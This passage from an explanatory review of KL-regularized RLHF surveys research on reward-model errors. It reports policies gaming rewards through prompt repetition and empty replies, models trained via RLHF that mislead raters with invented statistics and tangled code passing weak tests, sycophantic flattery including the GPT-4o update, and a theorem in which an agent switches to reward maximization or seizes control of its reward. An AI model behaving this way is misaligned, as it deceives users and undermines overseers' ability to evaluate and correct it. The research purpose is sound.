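| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. Ordinary RLHF usually produced decent responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting, so a developer who had tested the reward models only that way would have badly underestimated how many errors they contained.

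This closely matches the original measurement criticism, because a stronger attack overturned the impression that a weaker one had given. The result also depends on the judge. The Llama judge classified only 24% of the attacks on the 70B model as successful, compared with 83% for people. The researchers note that the attacks may fool language-model judges.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger to an ordinary run, because Adv-RM uses the second reward model to steer towards bad responses and nothing in RLHF does that. Adv-RM shows that the errors exist, but ordinary training may not reach them.

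Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, partly because of how the attacks were trained. The attacks on the Skywork and 340B models used the 70B model as $R_2$, so training selected responses that the 70B model scored poorly. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a developer could catch most errors by consulting a second model.

### Different optimizers at equal KL

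The researchers then added about 1,000 of the attacks to the reward model's training data as examples of bad responses. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. That alone is weak evidence of robustness because, as critics argued about image classifiers, a new attack might still succeed.

Using the hardened reward model in ordinary RLHF provides better evidence. The policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model, so robustness to a deliberate attack carried over, at least partly, to an optimizer that was not designed to find errors. In a test that used a large reward model as the true reward, the best policy was only slightly better than with the conventional model, and most of the benefit came from avoiding the later decline. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF.

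None of this establishes what happens at equal KL. The paper doesn't report the attacking policies' divergence, so a KL budget might have excluded many of the attacks or hardly any. If the starting model repeats the prompt in one response out of a million, a policy that always does so has a divergence of 13.8 nats, not far beyond the range Gao and colleagues covered with best-of-n. Long stretches of gibberish would probably require far more. The number of training steps is a poor substitute for divergence, since a run three times as long may not move the policy three times as far, especially against a hardened reward model. Other researchers found that policies tend to drift less when they train against such models.

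The evidence that compares optimizers by divergence suggests that a KL budget chosen for one optimizer does not suit another. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n began to overoptimize at a lower divergence than reinforcement learning did against the same reward models. There is also no general reason to expect optimizers to behave alike at the same divergence, because a KL ball contains many policies and each optimizer moves through them differently. To test whether a reward model remains reliable under optimization, a developer would need to run several optimizers against it, including one that searches for errors, and have people judge the outputs of each at the same divergences.

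## The reference policy as starting point and human raters as judges

Critics of the norm ball objected that an attacker need not start from an ordinary image that the classifier handles correctly. In that form, the objection does not apply to RLHF, where training always starts from the reference policy. But nobody has certified the reference policy at the centre of a KL ball, whereas researchers know the correct label for the photograph at the centre of a norm ball. No KL budget can exclude a fault that the reference policy already has, because the policy's divergence from itself is zero.

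Image researchers who dropped the norm bound could still rely on people to say whether a clear picture shows a bird or a bicycle. RLHF could drop its KL budget in the same way only if raters recognized good answers about as reliably, and there is evidence that training the model can make raters less accurate.

### Distance from the people imitated

The reference policy is a language model that imitates text people wrote. A developer who trusts those people would like the trained policy to stay close to them, but can measure only its distance from the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that even if the people and the trained policy are both within an arbitrarily small KL divergence of the reference policy, the divergence of the trained policy from the people can be infinite.

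Suppose that careful writers never insult a reader, and that a model trained on their work does so once in a million replies. The divergence of the writers from the model is a millionth of a nat, but the divergence of the model from the writers is infinite, because the model sometimes insults readers and the writers never do. A policy could insult readers in up to 9.5% of replies while its developer measured a modest divergence from the model of at most 1 nat.

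This happens because KL divergence is asymmetric. An imitator minimizes the divergence of people's distribution from its own, averaged over text people wrote. Its loss rises sharply if it gives a low probability to something people often write, but barely increases if it gives a small probability to something they never write. RLHF measures the divergence in the other direction, averaged over the trained policy's outputs, and a reward-seeking policy can amplify these small leftover probabilities.

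### New situations

Cohen and colleagues also argue that more data will not remove these leftovers. Their main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program of $n$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$, so simpler explanations count for more, and a program's weight falls when it predicts badly. Given a record of what trusted people did, the method imitates them extremely thoroughly.

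The proof considers an event that has never happened before:

1. Take any program that predicts the people's behaviour, and add an exception: once the event occurs, act so as to earn close to the maximum reward.
2. The exception makes the program longer by at most $\Delta$ bits, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
3. Until the event occurs, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
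4. When the event does occur, the imitator therefore gives every course of action at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that a reward maximizer would give it.
5. A policy that imitates people until the event and maximizes reward afterwards has a divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta \log 2$ nats.

(The printed theorem divides by $\log 2$ instead, which gives a bound about twice as large.) The $\Delta$ bits have to describe the event, the reward and the target reward level, and include a small fixed amount of search code. The result does not depend on how well the people behaved.

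The amount of training data matters only because a longer record contains more events, so the simplest event not yet in it takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. As illustrations, they compare the simplest new thing that happened to a person last month with the simplest new thing in that person's second month of life, and they note that self-driving cars still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

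How much this matters depends on how long the policy acts. A budget of 10 nats covers only about 14 bits, which is hardly enough for any program, so the theorem gives little reason to worry about a chatbot that answers one question. But the theorem concerns a limit on the policy's whole lifetime, and a policy that starts by imitating people uses none of that limit while it does so. If the exception took 1,000 bits, it would use 693 nats, about the total for 70 replies at 10 nats each. The danger also depends on the agent being clever enough to find a strategy such as seizing control of its own reward, and on nearly maximal reward requiring something of that kind.

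### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, using a version of Mixtral, an open language model, that had not been trained to follow instructions. Mixtral wrote the student's half of a conversation and also served as the reference policy for an agent that wrote the teacher's half. After each student reply, a small sentiment model scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward.

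The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning. They therefore built the limit into the policy, giving each 256-token conversation a total budget of 10 or 20 nats. At every token, the agent chose what share of its remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the agent's preferred probabilities with Mixtral's until the divergence matched that share. The researchers consider this more robust than the fixed penalty.

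With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to bring an empty reply, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Both changes used up KL budget early in the conversation. After that, staying silent added almost no KL divergence, because Mixtral itself now gave continued silence a high probability. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but the agent used nearly all of it to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

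GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations. The less optimized teacher won most of the comparisons.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The researchers also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They advise developers to consider total divergence, since a policy needs to diverge only once to derail a conversation and can then stay off course until it ends.

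An outcome within 10 nats can have a probability as low as about one in 22,000 under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations. They therefore guess that the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. That would be a practical example of the gap between an imitator and the people it imitates, but they did not measure the agent's distance from those people. Text collected from the internet may contain many broken transcripts with blank lines, and language models tend to continue any pattern that has appeared a few times.

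The experiment supports only part of the theory. With a small KL budget, the policy switched to a simple behaviour to which the imitator gave some probability. The theorem also requires that high-reward behaviour tend to be simple. The experiment does not establish this, since silence earned high reward only because of how this particular reward worked. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that both Mixtral and the training were too weak to test the theory directly. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

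### An imitator that asks for help

They propose changing the centre of the KL ball to a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose the chance that a teacher stays silent is 2%, 0.1% and zero under the three remaining explanations. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average these and get a positive probability, but the pessimistic imitator takes the lowest, which is zero. Any policy with a finite KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator must therefore also give silence zero probability.

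If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people themselves do. Every log ratio is then at least as large when the developer measures it against the imitator as when measuring it against the people, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{people})$$

A policy within a given KL budget, measured from the imitator, is therefore within the same budget measured from the people. A developer can make the set large enough that the probability of it always containing the true explanation is as close to one as desired.

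Because the imitator takes the lowest probability each time, its probabilities usually add up to less than one. The remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help. If the explanations disagree badly, there may be no policy within the budget, and the agent has to stop and ask. These requests eventually become rare, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time.

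Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, even approximately, for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models and taking the lowest probability might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. They also accept that a policy tied closely to human behaviour could not do everything a superhuman system could. The guarantee covers only things the trusted people never do, so it would not prevent flattery or honest mistakes, which careful people also produce.

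### References that are too sure of themselves

An imitator can also fail in the opposite direction. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots that learn partly from expert demonstrations. A neural network first learns to imitate the expert by predicting a normal distribution over movements in each situation. A second policy then learns by trial and error, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the imitator.

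Near the demonstrations, the imitator's distribution had a sensible width. In situations the expert had never visited, where the imitator should have been unsure, the width shrank almost to zero. The divergence between two normal distributions contains the term

$$\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are the movements that the policy and the imitator favour and $\sigma_0$ is the imitator's width. If the width falls to a tenth, this term grows a hundredfold. The penalty then dragged the policy towards poor guesses about unfamiliar situations, and learning became slow and unstable. Setting a minimum width would avoid infinite penalties but still pull the policy the wrong way. Rudner and colleagues instead replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data, and the robots then learned much better.

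This evidence comes from continuous movements, and a language model's probabilities may not collapse in the same way. But it does show that a KL penalty can be far too strict, as well as too loose, where the imitator has no data. Rudner and colleagues want the reference to spread its probability more widely in unfamiliar situations so that the policy can learn, while Cohen and colleagues want it to withhold probability there so that the policy can't exploit it. Before adjusting the reference, a developer has to know which failure is more likely, and they can't determine that from the divergence alone.

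### When the rater is the target

In the bird-or-bicycle contest, the correct label was whatever all the judges agreed on, so the judges could hardly be wrong. But a rater can be wrong about whether a program is correct, because that doesn't depend on the rater's opinion. Training that rewards the rater's approval can therefore improve the program or make its errors harder to see.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happens. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program for a difficult problem. People then judged outputs for 250 questions, from before and after RLHF. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes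 per answer. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They earned more money for correct judgements.

The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on users' preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programming. A pilot study had found that people wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human judgements (0.59) nearly as well as two people's judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

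| | Reading, specialized reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. With the specialized reward, raters ended up making more errors than they would have by tossing a coin.

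The trained reading model still invented evidence, but more convincingly than before. In one case it made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent, whereas the original model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained coding model wrote programs with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Raters found this code hard to follow, so they relied on tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test a rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

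Carelessness doesn't explain the results. Raters used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the initial model's. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors when judging outputs produced after RLHF. But the models were small by current standards, and the researchers note that they did not vary the raters' ability or try more detailed forms of feedback.

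These findings weaken the argument that fresh labels can replace a robust reward model, because if raters approve of bad outputs, their labels confirm the reward model's errors. Wen and colleagues add that developers who check a few examples by hand may also be misled into believing that the model has improved.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI met a version of this problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably sycophantic, so that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

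The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, the company also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised that behaviour problems can block a release even when the evaluation results look good.

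OpenAI's account does not mention KL divergence, so the episode is no evidence about how well a KL budget works. It does show the weakness of judging a model by its users' approval. Users' ratings had helped train the model, and users' approval in the trial then helped clear it for release, so the trial had the same faults as the training signal. The experts, whose impressions were not part of the reward, came closer to noticing the problem.

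### Whether flattery is cheap in KL

A KL budget might still protect against flattery and persuasive errors if they were rare under the reference policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much a KL-penalized policy amplifies them. For one prompt that contains a false belief, let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy agrees with the belief. At the optimum, the probability of agreement changes by

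$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses that agree, $m_0$ is the average over the rest, and $Z$ is the average over all responses. The policy becomes more sycophantic whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The change is greatest when the reference policy is undecided, and almost disappears when $p$ is close to zero.

For instance, suppose the reward model scores both kinds of response alike except for a bonus of 0.1 for agreement, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, a model that agreed half the time will agree 73% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the reference policy. One that agreed 1% of the time will agree 2.7% of the time.

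The averages also depend heavily on the highest scores, especially when the penalty is weak. A reward model may score corrections higher on average but still give a few agreeable responses extremely high scores. Light optimization would then make the policy less sycophantic, while strong optimization would make it more sycophantic. A developer who tested only the lightly optimized policy would miss the increase.

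The remaining question is how often the reference policy flatters. Many researchers had assumed that preference training creates sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides some evidence for this, reporting that two forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning in a 52-billion-parameter model, while a third showed no clear trend. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models whose developers had published a checkpoint after every stage of training. They compared the checkpoint just before preference training, the usual reference policy, with the one just after.

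| Sycophantic behaviour | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 51–61% | 45–64% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 80–92% | 82–92% |
| Flatters or avoids criticism when giving advice | 75–84% | 74–88% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of it was there already.

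Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two tendencies that other studies had mixed, favouring an answer suggested in the prompt and giving in when a user objects. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on multiple-choice questions. All the base models, which had only learned to predict text, already favoured the suggested answer, and gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable source's. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which this tendency appeared within the first few billion tokens of training. Base models mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason, but every model with later training gave in more often than its base model, including those trained only on example responses. Yao and colleagues also cite work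 that places most of the increase at the preference stage, so researchers have not settled which stage contributes most.

None of these studies reports how much KL divergence flattery requires, but the published rates allow a rough estimate. In Yang and colleagues' study, OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time before preference training and 93.5% of the time at the end of all its training. That increase can require as little as 0.08 nats. Raising the model's rate of giving in to objections from 60.5% to 100% could require as little as 0.5 nats. These are minimums, and making the model always give in would require far more if it started out always giving in on some questions and never on others.

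The same calculation applies to persuasive errors. Before RLHF, the models that Wen and colleagues studied already convinced raters that 30% to 47% of their wrong outputs were correct, and the increases after RLHF could have required as little as 0.07 to 0.12 nats of KL divergence. The actual divergence may have been much larger, since the trained models also changed how they wrote. A KL budget small enough to rule out such increases would also rule out most useful training, because at 0.1 nats the mean of a normally distributed reward can rise by at most 0.45 standard deviations.

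Flattery therefore probably requires little KL divergence from most current reference policies. The inference is weaker for persuasive errors, because the reference policy may produce subtle arguments or deliberately tangled programs much less often than ordinary agreement.

### Other judges

One way to avoid fooling the rater is to reward only what a program can check. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with the true answers as the reward. Correctness improved, and training increased raters' acceptance of wrong outputs far less than it had under the original rewards. On the reading task, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, because the reward didn't depend on them, and raters often said they were unsure. On the programming task, raters became more confident and better calibrated.

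But the check has to be thorough. The programming reward that misled people was also an automatic check, but it used only two easy tests per program. The one that didn't mislead them used the full set, which averaged 34 tests. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a supposedly verifiable reward favours agreement over correctness, it is badly specified. Even a good check doesn't constrain behaviour it doesn't cover. During OLMo 3's last stage of training, which used verifiable rewards, its agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. This is only one model, but the rise was larger than any that preference training produced in the study.

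Shapira and colleagues suggest a correction for rewards that come from people. They find the policy closest in KL to the result of ordinary RLHF among those no more sycophantic than the reference policy, and show that a penalty for agreement produces it. This limits a specific behaviour directly, which a KL budget cannot do. But their measure counts only agreement with false beliefs, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. A policy that is as sycophantic as the reference may also already flatter most users.

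Another option is to use experts with more time. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues used answers from groups of three to five people with no time limit as the correct ones, but they consider such judgements too expensive for large-scale training. Giving the training-data labellers more time may not be enough either. The specialized reward model was trained on judgements made without a time limit, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted still rose by 24 points. The reward model may have lost some of what the labellers noticed, or the policy may have found arguments that their data did not cover.

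Developers can also give raters tools, such as a second model that criticizes the output, writes tests, divides the task into smaller parts or argues the opposite side. Wen and colleagues consider this promising but note that most of the research has not tested such tools on subtle, misleading errors. They tested one automatic aid, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at identifying faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on models that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead raters.
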